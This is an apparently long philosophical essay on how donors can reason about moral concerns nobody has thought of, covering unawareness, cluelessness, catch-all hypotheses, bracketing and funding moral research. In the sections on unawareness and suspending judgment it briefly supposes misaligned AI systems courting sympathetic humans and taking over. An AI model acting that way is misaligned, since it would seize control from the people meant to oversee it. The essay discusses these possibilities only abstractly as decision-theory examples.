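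In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan blames these oversights on what historians call the principle of plenitude, the belief that whatever can happen does happen, again and again. On his reading, Aristotle reasoned that if a species could disappear forever, this would have happened already. The Roman poet Lucretius thought that our world would perish but that no kind of creature could disappear forever.

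Even scientists who took disasters seriously kept the assumption. Edmond Halley thought a comet could destroy every living thing on Earth, but Moynihan found that Halley placed such disasters in an endless cycle of returning civilisations. Many people also believed that other planets were full of humanlike beings. These beliefs weakened as naturalists found fossils of animals that no longer existed. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species.

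Historians of the idea disagree on some details. An essay in Salon (2023) points out that some ancient writers expected humanity to die out, while also assuming that it was indestructible. The essay dates the major changes later than Moynihan does, with the first in the mid-nineteenth century and the other three in the past 80 years. Moynihan accepts that nobody can be sure of finding an idea's first appearance, because most thoughts leave no record.

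The main obstacle was thus a false belief about nature, together with some missing concepts. Probability theory began only in the sixteenth century, and without it people had no good way to reason about disasters that had never happened. But a better theory would have been little use to a Roman who feared comets, since he could not have deflected one. By contrast, when Edward Teller worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, scientists could have stopped building it until they were sure it would not. According to Moynihan, work went ahead, and scientists later concluded that the question had needed more research.

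Germ theory also had to displace a false belief, but people could have acted to prevent infection without the theory. Doctors before the late nineteenth century wanted their patients to live, so their values were not the obstacle. Many of them blamed disease on bad air and had no concept of a particular microbe causing a particular disease. Even so, ports had quarantined ships for centuries. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply, though he could not explain why in terms of germs. Many colleagues rejected his advice, although they could have followed it without the right theory if they had been willing to trust the results.

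Concern for animals is late in a different sense. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls an idea "behind its time" if people could have had it much earlier than they did. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time (updated)*, one reader suggested that philosophers should have agreed long ago that it is wrong to keep and kill animals in misery merely to eat them. Another replied that arguments for vegetarianism go back at least to the ancient Greeks and to Jainism, an Indian religion. The merchant of 1700 may never have come across the idea, but other people had held it for two thousand years.

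False beliefs about what animals feel played some part, but the larger obstacle was that most people gave animals' interests little or no weight, which was also convenient. People in the past could have acted on concern for animals more easily than on fear of comets. Those who depended on animals for survival had little choice, but many others could have eaten less meat or treated their animals better.

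Slavery is closer to the case of animals than to that of extinction. Tabarrok's *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) lists abolition, equal rights for women and religious toleration among ideas that were morally obvious long before they were politically feasible. The victims certainly knew that something was wrong. In most of the worst cases in Williams's induction, then, powerful people dismissed a concern that somebody had already raised. This makes those cases weaker evidence that the gravest wrongs are ones nobody has conceived of.

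History probably understates how common unconceived concerns are, though, because the record cannot include any that people in 1700 missed and we are still missing.

### Objections to the induction

The examples are suspect because people choose them with hindsight. Those who make the argument usually mention slavery but leave out the many past practices that did no harm. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute over the "pessimistic induction", which infers from the failure of past scientific theories that present ones are probably false too. Mizrahi argues in *The pessimistic induction* that the inference is fallacious when read as a generalisation from past cases.

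Williams can answer the point about hindsight, because his argument depends on the share of societies with at least one catastrophic practice, not the share of practices that are wrong. A society with a thousand harmless customs and one slave market still counts. A milder version of the objection holds, because societies copied their neighbours and inherited customs from earlier generations. A hundred slave-owning generations are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent cases would be.

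A harder objection is that moral progress may have already corrected most of the errors. Suppose a society starts with 20 catastrophic errors. If each generation corrects a tenth of those left, about 2.4 remain after 20 generations. If each corrects a fifth, about 0.2 remain, and the society is quite likely to have none. Nobody knows the real rate or the starting number.

Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not. He also notes that our society is changing faster than Rome did, and that change creates new opportunities for error. Factory farming, for example, dates to around the 1920s, according to one of the Daily Nous readers. These points make it hard to believe that we have no errors left, but they do not show that we have as many as the Romans did.

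Roush argues in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* that earlier scientists' failures should lower our confidence in current science only if their unreliability bears on our own, which depends partly on how our methods differ from theirs. Moral debate has improved its methods in at least one way, since women and the descendants of slaves now take part. But animals and future people cannot speak for themselves, so this improvement helps least with errors about them.

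Another objection is that the induction judges the past by present values. If values simply drifted, every generation would look back on its ancestors with horror, and a devout European of 1400 would feel the same about us. Moynihan thinks there has been real progress, and says that reading old texts changed his mind about this. He cites the theologian William Paley, who around 1800 defended mosquitoes and mice with an argument few people would make now, that by filling places without people they kept the amount of value in the world from falling too low.

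Even if Moynihan is wrong and values only drift, anyone who believes in moral truth should still think our values are likely to be mistaken, since they would have no reason to expect drift to have produced the right ones by now. Drift would, however, undermine the hope that later generations will know better. Karnofsky's approach depends on that hope, because there is little point in anticipating future values unless they are improvements.

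The last objection is that there may be no moral truth for a society to miss. Williams does not try to persuade people who think this, and says he is writing mainly for fellow moral realists, who hold that moral claims can be true whatever anyone believes. Karnofsky instead describes himself as a "quasi-realist" who is looking for patterns in the principles people would accept if they were more thoughtful and better informed. On that view, a society errs when it does things its members would condemn after learning and thinking more.

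This restores the argument for most anti-realists, since few people believe that nothing they could learn would change their values. But the conclusion is weaker, because people from different traditions might reflect carefully and still disagree, and then there would be no single error for all of them to find. Someone who thinks a society's values are correct just because it holds them can still reject the argument.

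### What the conclusion leaves open

Anyone who accepts some standard by which a whole society can be wrong seems justified in thinking it more likely than not that ours is overlooking or wrongly dismissing something serious. They should be less confident that it is something nobody has thought of, and neither argument gives a probability for that.

Williams suggests that societies should respond with research and flexible institutions, which could help whatever the error turns out to be. His arguments don't show which existing cause to favour. Suppose a donor gives each of ten independent possible errors a 10% chance, then learns that at least one is real. The chance of each rises to 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%, where 0.65 is the initial probability that at least one was real. Even if the chances were unequal or the errors correlated, all the chances would rise in the same proportion, so the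 news alone gives her no reason to move money between hens, prisons and future generations.

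## Whether expected value can count concerns nobody has thought of

A donor who believes that current moral thinking has missed something important can try to include the missing concern in her calculation. The donor with three causes, whose credences in her theories are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, could scale these down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 and put the remaining 0.1 on the claim that some theory not on her list is true. Philosophers call such a claim a catch-all hypothesis. It adds a fourth column to her table, and she then has to score health, hens and extinction risk under a theory she cannot describe.

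### How unawareness differs from a low credence

Someone with 1% credence that trees have rights can work out what those rights would mean for a logging company, multiply the result by 0.01, and revise the 1% as evidence comes in. Unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility, so an unaware person, like the merchant of 1700, has no credence to multiply or revise.

The donor with a catch-all is better placed than the merchant because she knows that she is missing something. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call this conscious unawareness in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They defend the view that the best acts are mostly those with the best effects on the far future, and there is much about the far future that we are unaware of.

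People can also conceive of a possibility too vaguely to assign it a value. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, asks how good it would be to campaign for the welfare of AI systems. Suppose it is hard to tell which systems feel anything, most people want to keep AI under tight control, and misaligned systems tend to cooperate with those who treat them well. This scenario is easy to state, but it doesn't settle whether the campaign does more good than harm. Splitting the possibilities more finely helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no questions divide the future into 1,024 cases, but each case still contains possibilities nobody has thought of and so needs its own catch-all.

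### What the catch-all does to the average

If the donor's credence in the catch-all is q, then for any two causes:

difference in average = (1 − q) × (difference on the listed theories) + q × (difference under the catch-all)

On the listed theories, extinction risk beats hens by 101.6 − 20 = 81.6. With q at 0.1, that lead shrinks to 0.9 × 81.6 = 73.4. Hens overtake only if they beat extinction risk by more than 734 under the catch-all. That is about 1.6 times the gap of 460 between the two causes on the theory that counts future people, so an undiscovered theory with somewhat larger stakes could reverse the ranking. The donor cannot tell whether it would, and her average is undefined until she adds an assumption about the catch-all term.

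The natural assumption is that the unlisted theory is as likely to favour hens by any given amount as to favour extinction risk by that amount. The expected difference is then zero, so the last term vanishes whatever the donor's credence in the catch-all. This result requires some limit on the stakes, because if enormous stakes are likely enough, the expected value may not exist even when the possibilities are symmetric. A donor who accepts symmetry should fund exactly what she would have funded had she ignored missing concerns.

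But a small departure from symmetry can change the ranking. Suppose the unlisted theory has a 60% chance of favouring hens and a 40% chance of favouring extinction risk, by the same amount either way. Hens then move ahead once that amount passes about 3,700. If the chances are 51% and 49%, the amount has to pass about 37,000. These amounts are large, but the donor's third theory already raised the value of extinction risk work 250-fold, from 2 to 500.

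There are reasons to expect undiscovered moral concerns to favour some causes over others, but these reasons support different causes. Past moral corrections have mostly extended concern to more beings, which might favour work for animals over work for people who already receive that concern. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to act on a moral discovery, which favours work on extinction risk. But if the discovery is that humans do vast harm to something nobody has considered, preventing extinction looks less valuable.

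Learning something new can also break a symmetry that seemed reasonable before. In DiGiovanni's example, the campaigner for AI welfare realises that her campaign might help misaligned systems take over by winning them human sympathy. She should think less of the campaign, but whether she should also become more pessimistic about the effects she hasn't thought of depends on how she came to notice this objection rather than others. People who are eager to act may mostly notice reasons for acting, cautious people may mostly notice dangers, and everyone hears more about whatever interests their friends. It is very hard to tell which way the resulting sample of considerations is biased, or by how much.

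The donor could avoid some of this by normalising. If she equalises the variance of every theory, including the unlisted one, then with three causes no theory can separate two of them by more than about 2.45 units. Health led hens by 0.58 under that rule and led extinction risk by more. So as long as her credence in the catch-all is below about 19%, no undiscovered theory could displace health as her first choice. This is an advantage of normalising, which is also easier to justify here than before, since she can hardly claim that a theory she has never encountered shares a unit with the ones she knows. But normalising also rules out in advance the discovery that would matter most, that far more is at stake than she thought.

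### Models of growing awareness

In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for how a person should revise her beliefs when a new possibility occurs to her. She lowers her credences in the old possibilities by the same proportion, leaving their ratios unchanged. If the donor discovers a fourth theory and gives it 0.2, her credences in the other three become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16.

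Steele and Stefánsson think the ratios should sometimes change. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see them going into your best friend's house and suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two of them may be planning your surprise party. That would explain what you saw, so an affair becomes less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends. A new moral theory could likewise change the ratios between old theories by explaining away an intuition that had supported one of them but not the others.

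Both accounts concern what to believe after the discovery, but the donor has to choose before it. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø model someone who expects to discover consequences she cannot now imagine, and they assign those consequences a utility derived from her choices. That utility reflects whether she dreads the unknown or looks forward to it, but it can't be used to determine which attitude is right.

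Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful that someone can score the catch-all from experience, by looking at how surprises turned out in similar past decisions. This is sensible for a drug regulator, who knows what happened after thousands of earlier approvals. But the donor has only a handful of major moral discoveries to go on, and no settled view of which ones the next will resemble.

The philosopher Joe Roussos raised this difficulty in a 2021 talk, *Unawareness for Longtermists*. People who use a catch-all seldom say where its value comes from. He also noted that unawareness is a much smaller problem for a charity evaluator such as GiveWell, which tries only to help a particular population in the fairly near future. For a donor with such limited aims, most of what she can't conceive of won't affect whether she succeeds.

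### The compass model

Another approach drops the catch-all and asks how far the donor's whole moral outlook points in the wrong direction. Nick Bostrom has compared altruists to travellers who cannot be sure that their compass is accurate. A little geometry makes this exact. Suppose the donor's moral beliefs point one way, what really matters lies another way, and the angle between them is θ. Then:

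real progress = apparent value × cos θ

If θ is 60 degrees, half the apparent value remains. At 90 degrees none remains, because she is walking at right angles to her goal. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, so work that seems to do 100 units of good does 50 units of harm. Small errors lose little value, however. At 10 degrees the loss is only 1.5%, whether she spends a thousand dollars or a billion.

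Differentiating gives the value of a little more discovery, meaning anything that brings her beliefs closer to the truth:

marginal value of discovery = −apparent value × sin θ × (change in θ per extra dollar spent on discovery)

When discovery reduces the error, the last factor is negative, so the whole expression is positive. If the donor's work has an apparent value of 100, removing one degree of error is worth about 0.3 units when θ is 10 degrees, 1.5 when it is 60, and 1.7 when it is 90. Discovery is therefore worth most when her beliefs are unrelated to the truth, and its value grows with the amount she spends acting on them.

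This seems to favour moral research over everything else, but the model is much less useful for choosing between existing causes. If all three causes share an angle of 60 degrees, their scores fall from 10, 20 and 101.6 to 5, 10 and 50.8. The ranking stays the same, as it does for any shared angle below 90 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees all the causes are worthless, and beyond that the order reverses, so the cause with the best apparent score does the most harm.

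The donor has a reason to move money only if the causes have different angles or affect the angle differently. If extinction risk is at 85 degrees and hen welfare is at 50, reducing extinction risk is worth about 8.9 and improving hen welfare about 12.9. The difference in angle has to be big, because even if hen welfare were exactly on course, at 0 degrees, extinction risk would fall behind it only past about 79 degrees. Moral research can also score well because it corrects the direction of everything else, though how much it does so per dollar is a separate question.

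The model doesn't estimate the angle, and there is no agreed way to bound it. History suggests that it isn't zero, but it could be 10 degrees or 100. A donor who is unsure of the angle should average the cosines rather than the angles. If 0 and 120 degrees are equally likely, the average angle is 60 degrees, which would leave half of the apparent value, but averaging the cosines leaves only a quarter. If she knows so little that every direction is equally likely, the average cosine is zero and every cause is worthless in expectation, which few people could believe of malaria nets.

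Another limitation of the compass model is that an act can turn out worse than it looked but never better, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Yet an undiscovered concern could easily make a minor cause far more valuable than anyone thinks, and that possibility is why people look for Cause X. The model illustrates well why direction matters, but a donor shouldn't use it to set a budget.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

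Unawareness is one source of cluelessness. A person is clueless when she has no non-arbitrary basis for judging whether an act does more good than harm overall. Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of cluelessness in a 2016 paper. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) sets out her account and then criticises part of it.

Greaves imagines someone stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people on their way home, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children exist. Those children's lives affect others for thousands of years. The consequences may be enormous, but the helper has no more reason to think that helping would lead to a tyrant's birth and not helping to a saint's than the reverse. If the two possibilities are equally likely, their effects cancel in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks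 the helper can ignore it.

Friederich points out that even this case is not perfectly symmetric, because helping the lady makes it more likely that, in five years, the helper will have befriended her or fallen in love with her son. He therefore requires only that there be no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better than the other's.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children, which may affect the size of the population. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether this would be good or bad for later generations, and the effects on them could be larger than the benefit to the children. A donor can therefore be clueless even about effects she has already thought of. Unawareness adds to the difficulty, because she also has some reasons to expect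 the effects nobody has thought of to be good and some to expect them to be bad.

A donor can appeal to symmetry to leave simple cluelessness out of her calculation, but not complex cluelessness, because she has already found considerations that are not symmetric. Greaves responded by aiming at the long term directly, working to prevent extinction or permanent dystopia, so that the distant effects would be the purpose of the work instead of a side effect.

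### Whether unawareness is only more uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill don't think that unawareness calls for a new way of choosing. Everyone describes the world coarsely. Thinking of a finer distinction might change an act's expected value, but so might learning any ordinary fact, and it isn't irrational to choose without knowing every fact. They imagine medieval altruists who, trying to benefit the far future, would probably have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and missed the value of science. Those altruists would have been badly wrong but could still have chosen reasonably given what they knew, and we may be in a similar position.

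If this is right, the donor may keep using her best estimates, perhaps including a rough score for the catch-all. But this only answers the charge that she is irrational, and she may want more than that. It also gives her no way to find the rough score.

The strongest counter-argument is that the two cases differ in whether a person can weigh the possible outcomes. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, doesn't know which one kills, but she can weigh a cure against a death. Someone can't weigh outcomes she has not conceived of. Often this is harmless, as when she treats a headache or picks a present for an old friend. It becomes serious when the unconceived outcomes determine whether the act is good or bad overall, a condition known as determinative unawareness. Anyone who wants to improve the whole future, for every being in it, is plausibly in that condition, and the medieval altruists certainly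 were.

So the disagreement is partly about aims. Ordinary uncertainty is a fair description of the situation of a donor who wants fewer children to die of malaria this decade, but a much less convincing one for a donor who wants the best possible universe.

### Suspending judgment

DiGiovanni develops the counter-argument into a rule that one act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. When nothing justifies one exact probability, he uses a set of them. For example, a misaligned superintelligence that takes over might turn everything in reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. It is reasonable to give these outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and also reasonable to give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the outcomes are worth 0 and 10 (invented values), the expected value is 2 under the first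 assignment and 8 under the second, and he keeps both values rather than settling on 5.

Suppose the three-cause donor thinks that each cause could score anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000 under the catch-all, and that no number in that range is better supported than another. With credence 0.1 in the catch-all, extinction risk is worth between −9 and 191, and hens between −82 and 118. Some assignments of scores favour extinction risk and others favour hens, so she can't rank them. Adding 50 to the value of the hen campaigns wouldn't change this, whereas it would break a tie. If the range were only −300 to 300, extinction risk would win under every assignment.

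The conclusion therefore depends on how wide the range should be. DiGiovanni thinks it should be very wide for any attempt to do good impartially. He gives rough figures for AI control, which is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. Such work might cut the chance that AI permanently displaces humans by 2 percentage points, or might raise it by 1, for example by making companies complacent. He admits he made these numbers up, which he says illustrates his point that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. Greaves and MacAskill disagree. They do not think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as little as 0.001 lives per $100.

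If DiGiovanni is right, concern for the overall good gives the donor no reason to prefer any of her three causes to the others, or to doing nothing. She could still have other reasons, such as loyalty, honesty or compassion for people she can see.

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report 76 entries. The three judges did not award the largest prize, of up to $50,000, because none of the essays had changed their minds significantly. Their decision is fairly weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had contributed several of its main points.

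Two of the winning essays would still give the donor some guidance. Aldred and Tremlett list Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* as the winner. Thornley considers acts that are not best under any reasonable assignment. For each such act, some lottery between other acts does better under every reasonable assignment. The three options used to test Newberry and Ord's parliament had this structure, since a coin toss between A and B was worth 5 under both theories and C only 4. If assignments replace theories, even a donor who can't rank A against B has a reason to reject C. One judge replied that an act could be best under one assignment and terrible under another, so being best under one is a weak reason to choose it.

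Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. Under DiGiovanni's rule, a single assignment can block a verdict that all the others support. Vinding suggests dividing the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The ranges for extinction risk and hens have midpoints of 91.4 and 18 and half-widths of 100 each, so extinction risk is preferable to a degree of 73.4 ÷ 200, or about 0.37. This seems closer to how people use weak evidence, and the donor would still fund extinction risk, but with less conviction. However, the result depends on where the ranges end, and a judge objected that those boundaries are hopelessly fuzzy.

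The fuzziness is also a problem for suspending judgment. Another entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that there is no clear line between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too coarsely to do so. If a range of 300 is acceptable and a range of 1,000 is not, anyone who favors suspending judgment has to explain why the donor's ignorance is closer to 1,000. DiGiovanni's examples make a wide range plausible for the fate of the universe, but they don't establish how wide it is.

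### Effects that someone can check

Friederich thinks that cluelessness is a smaller problem for near-term charities than Greaves believed, and a larger one for work on the long term. He bases this on how stable a causal link is. Stable effects can be studied. Flicking a switch, for example, turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Helping the old lady, however, leads to a particular child's birth only because countless other things also happened that day. Such fragile effects are usually cases of simple cluelessness, and he thinks nobody is responsible for them.

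He divides the worry about malaria nets accordingly. If saving lives generally led to overpopulation and collapse, decades of data should show it, but life expectancy has risen and extreme poverty has fallen. If nets had regular side effects where they are distributed, researchers could look for them. GiveWell looked at insecticide resistance, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities, and skilled workers leaving more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. The remaining possibility, that one of the children saved becomes a brutal military leader, is fragile enough to ignore.

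Work on the long term has fewer such checks. Research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might reduce the danger from climate change, but it might also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions, and a trial large enough to reveal any harm could itself cause that harm. Cutting nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting, and research on dangerous pathogens could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. Friederich accepts that the stakes may still justify this work, but denies that it is a way to escape complex cluelessness.

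For the three-cause donor, this favours health, and perhaps hen campaigns, whose effects on cages can be counted. But somebody had already thought of GiveWell's four side effects. Checking them did not test for a moral concern nobody has thought of, and no trial of bed nets could, because researchers measure only what they think might matter. Being easier to check also doesn't make a cause more valuable. If the donor moves her money from extinction risk to health on these grounds, she is deciding to give less weight to effects she can't verify.

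### Bracketing what one cannot assess

In a 2025 proposal, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues turn that decision into a rule called bracketing. The donor sets aside the effects about which she is clueless and compares acts by their remaining effects. She claims only that the bracketed effects give her no reason to choose either act, since she can't tell which act they favor. She doesn't have to claim that they cancel out.

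People disagree about what a rule like this should bracket. Suppose a donor is considering an act that will certainly reduce Ana's welfare by 1 unit. Either Ben or Cara will gain 10 units and the other will lose 5, but nobody can put even a rough probability on which of them will gain. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor evaluates the effects on each person separately. The act could be good or bad for Ben and for Cara, so only the harm to Ana is clear and the donor should refuse. Under top-down bracketing, the donor evaluates the effects on groups, starting with the largest. The three people together are certain to gain 4 units, so the donor should go ahead.

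The other essay that shared second place in the competition defended the bottom-up version, on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people rather than from totals. That seems hard to accept in this example, since refusing is certain to leave the group worse off. But Ana has a real complaint if the donor goes ahead, and neither of the others can say beforehand that refusing would wrong them.

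Bracketing may also fail to give an answer. As one judge notes in *Results*, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems likely to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If the effect on each group is clear but the donor can't tell whether the good outweighs the bad, considering the effects on individuals separately doesn't remove the problem.

The donor with three causes can bracket in at least two ways. If she sets aside only the catch-all, she decides using her listed theories and funds extinction risk, as she would under symmetry. If she thinks she is also clueless about how her work affects people in the distant future, she sets those effects aside too. Extinction risk then scores 2 under every theory, while health averages 10 and hens average 20, so she funds the hen campaigns. Her credences and her view of the undiscovered theory are the same in both cases,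 so her whole budget moves because of a change in whether she thinks she can foresee anything useful about the future.

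## How much to spend on looking for missed concerns

A donor can pay people to look for concerns she has missed, even though she cannot score those concerns before they are found. Whether she should depends on how likely they are to find something, how much she would change her giving as a result, and what the money would otherwise do.

### What moral information is worth

MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" for anything that ought to change a person's credence in a basic moral claim, whether it is an argument, an experience or an intuition. They value it as a decision theorist would value a weather forecast:

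value of moral information = sum, over all the possible findings, of (probability of the finding × expected choiceworthiness of the best option given that finding) − expected choiceworthiness of the best option now

Information has no value in this sense unless it might change what the person does.

Their example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give. Malaria nets provide a year of healthy life for every $100, so the whole grant would provide 100,000 years. Every $100 spent on campaigns against cages spares 3,800 hens a year in a cage. She thinks there is a 99% chance that this is worth nothing and a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. Spending the grant on campaigns therefore has an expected value of 38,000 healthy years, so she should fund nets. But if she learned that hens matter, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years, 3.7 million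 more than the nets. She has a 1% chance of learning this, so a definite answer is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of nets. If the money for it has to come out of the grant, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of the grant on the answer.

No amount of study will give her a definite answer. Suppose she can only look up which side most philosophers favour. If they are right 90% of the time, looking it up is worth about $2.3 million to her. If they are right 75% of the time, it is worth about $300,000, and below about 73% it is worth nothing, because she should still choose nets even if most philosophers favoured hens. A modest change in how much she trusts moral philosophy could therefore change her ideal research budget from large to zero. The research can be useful without convincing her that hens matter. At 90% reliability, a favourable verdict raises her credence only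 from 1% to 8.3%, but that is enough to move the whole grant to hens.

### Searching for something nobody has named

The head of the foundation knows which question to ask. A donor who suspects that she has missed something does not, but the same formula applies. Suppose she has $100 million, and each million does one unit of good in the best cause she knows. She has credence 0.2 that there is a missed concern on which money would do ten times as much good. A research programme would cost $5 million and have a 10% chance of finding the concern if it exists. The chance of a discovery is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so:

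expected value with research = 95 × (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) = 112.1

Without the research she would get 100. The programme breaks even at a 2.9% chance of finding the concern, and at a 10% chance she should be willing to pay up to about $15 million for it.

This is a generous case. The new concern might absorb only $50 million at the higher rate, and any further money might do no more good there than in the best known cause. The researchers might also announce a false concern, and money spent on it would do no good. Suppose this happens 5% of the time when they fail to find a real one. Finally, the donor or her board might balk at a strange conclusion and act on it only half the time.

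| Assumption | Expected value with research |
|---|---|
| As first stated | 112.1 |
| The concern can absorb only $50 million | 104.0 |
| 5% chance of a false alarm | 107.4 |
| Half a chance of acting on the finding | 103.6 |
| All three | 98.3 |

Each problem alone leaves the research worthwhile, but together they make it slightly worse than no research. With the other assumptions as first stated, the research is worthwhile unless more than about 86% of its announcements are false, because a real discovery does much more good than a mistake does harm.

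Two considerations favour research. The $5 million would come out of the donor's least promising grants, so she would give up less than 5% of the good she does. Other donors could also act on a discovery. If it led them to move another $100 million, and the new concern could absorb that much, the research would be worth a further 18 units.

The donor still needs a source for her probabilities. She cannot get the 0.2 from the argument that every society overlooks serious wrongs, since an overlooked wrong may offer nothing useful to fund. To estimate the chance of success, MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study changed one's mind and how much it improved one's decisions. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may just be a sign of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often overreact to new moral arguments, but add that self-interest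 and conformity make people slow to change their minds when they should.

### Williams's case for a research effort

Williams wants much more than 5% of a budget spent on the search. He compares the overlooked catastrophe to slavery and the Holocaust, which were worth fighting wars to end, and calls for a "War on Our Own Backwardness". He would consider lower living standards to pay for science and education, less privacy so that social scientists can collect more data, and less medical care for the dying, if there were reason to think these sacrifices would speed up progress.

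Most of the research he has in mind falls outside moral philosophy. Suppose a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a biologist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make a net that spares them. No dolphin benefits until the three combine what they know and then persuade fishermen or the legislators who regulate fishing. So he would also fund contact between disciplines and better ways of spreading good ideas.

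Williams also wants a society that can change course once it knows better, which partly means having savings to pay for the change. A country that decided to stop farming animals would have to retrain its meat workers and replant its fields. Car-dependent towns would be very hard to adapt if using private cars turned out to be seriously wrong. Laws can also be hard to change. The Americans who wrote Prohibition into the Constitution made it hard for a later majority to repeal, even though that majority would have seen how it worked. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

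The table gives some support to this part of his advice. Under the first set of assumptions, doubling the chance that the donor acts on a discovery is worth exactly as much as doubling the chance that anyone makes it. A foundation that has committed all its money for ten years, or hired only malaria specialists, therefore has less reason to pay for moral research.

Williams's case for sacrifice on the scale of a war is weaker. The size of a catastrophe does not justify a huge effort unless the effort would end it much sooner, and he doesn't estimate how much sooner that would be. He also admits that later generations might have to undo the extreme measures too.

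### Where to look

The best-known guide to the search is Vaughan's *Three Heuristics for Finding Cause X*, a follow-up to an October 2016 newsletter on MacAskill's idea. The first heuristic is to extend the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count, by asking which sentient beings people still ignore. The second is to look for coming technologies that could have large effects on sentient life. Work on AI safety began this way, and Vaughan also lists embryo selection and manufacturing with atomic precision. The third is to look for what Nick Bostrom calls crucial considerations, arguments that would warrant a major change of direction. One example is the claim that the future may contain far more value than the present and that people can affect it.

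One commenter pointed out that the heuristics come from causes people have already found, so they can't reveal a concern that only another method would uncover, and suggested keeping a list of methods that had failed. The same commenter could not see how to use the third heuristic to search, since finding a crucial consideration seems much the same as finding a big new cause. Another commenter thought that only the first heuristic had produced moral claims that later generations accepted.

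The history of missed concerns supports these criticisms. Extending the moral circle would have led the merchant of 1700 to care about animals, but it would not have led anyone to worry about human extinction, because people falsely believed that nature never loses a species for good. None of the three heuristics involves examining assumptions about nature and asking what would matter if they were wrong.

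### What the search has produced

Vaughan's examples of a wider moral circle included insects, which outnumber humans by about a billion to one on the estimate Vaughan gives, and digital minds (computer systems that might have experiences). Each has since become the subject of a small research field.

Rethink Priorities studies the welfare of invertebrates such as insects and shrimp. It expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all from donations earmarked for them.

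Work on digital minds grew quickly in 2025. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund launched a Digital Sentience Consortium that year to fund research on AI consciousness and welfare, and a conference on digital minds took place in Berkeley in November. But the field is still tiny, and in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* a Longview grantmaker counted only a few dozen people working on these questions full time. Longview's 2026 *Request for Proposals* still lists the shortage of people as the main bottleneck.

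Both concerns were already known in 2016. Jains have tried to avoid killing insects for more than two thousand years, and Vaughan could link to essays on both insects and digital minds. But the two concerns lacked evidence, researchers and money. They fit MacAskill's second version of Cause X, a problem that is known but wrongly neglected.

However, research has found gaps within these concerns. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff (2026), a Longview grantmaker, notes that even philosophers have written far less about what it is to experience something as good or bad than about consciousness, and less still about what this could mean for an AI system. The question matters because a system that was conscious but experienced nothing as good or bad might have no welfare to protect.

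Nobody has shown that insects or AI systems can suffer, so both concerns could prove unfounded. The record therefore supports some optimism about finding plausible ideas that lack funding, but it includes no clear case of a deliberate search finding a concern that nobody had raised. A donor may not mind, because a dollar does as much good on a neglected old idea as on an equally important new one. If so, her researchers should probably start with ideas that people have raised and dismissed, which are much easier to find.

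### Research that settles little

Paying for more moral philosophy looks less attractive if philosophers never agree. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues observe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) that few high-level philosophical debates have ever been settled, although the two sides often agree on which arguments are important. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, bears on whether a machine could have a mind. Masley reports in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* that 52% of professional philosophers accept or lean towards it, as do 60% of those who specialise in the mind. It would be hard to treat such a narrow majority as right 90% of the time, although these figures do not measure how reliable philosophers are.

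This is a good objection to funding more work on an old debate, such as the one between utilitarians and their critics. It has less force against work on a question that few people have examined, where one good argument can change credences a lot. Specialists' opinions also sometimes shift. MacAskill and colleagues say that philosophers are much more likely than the public to think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

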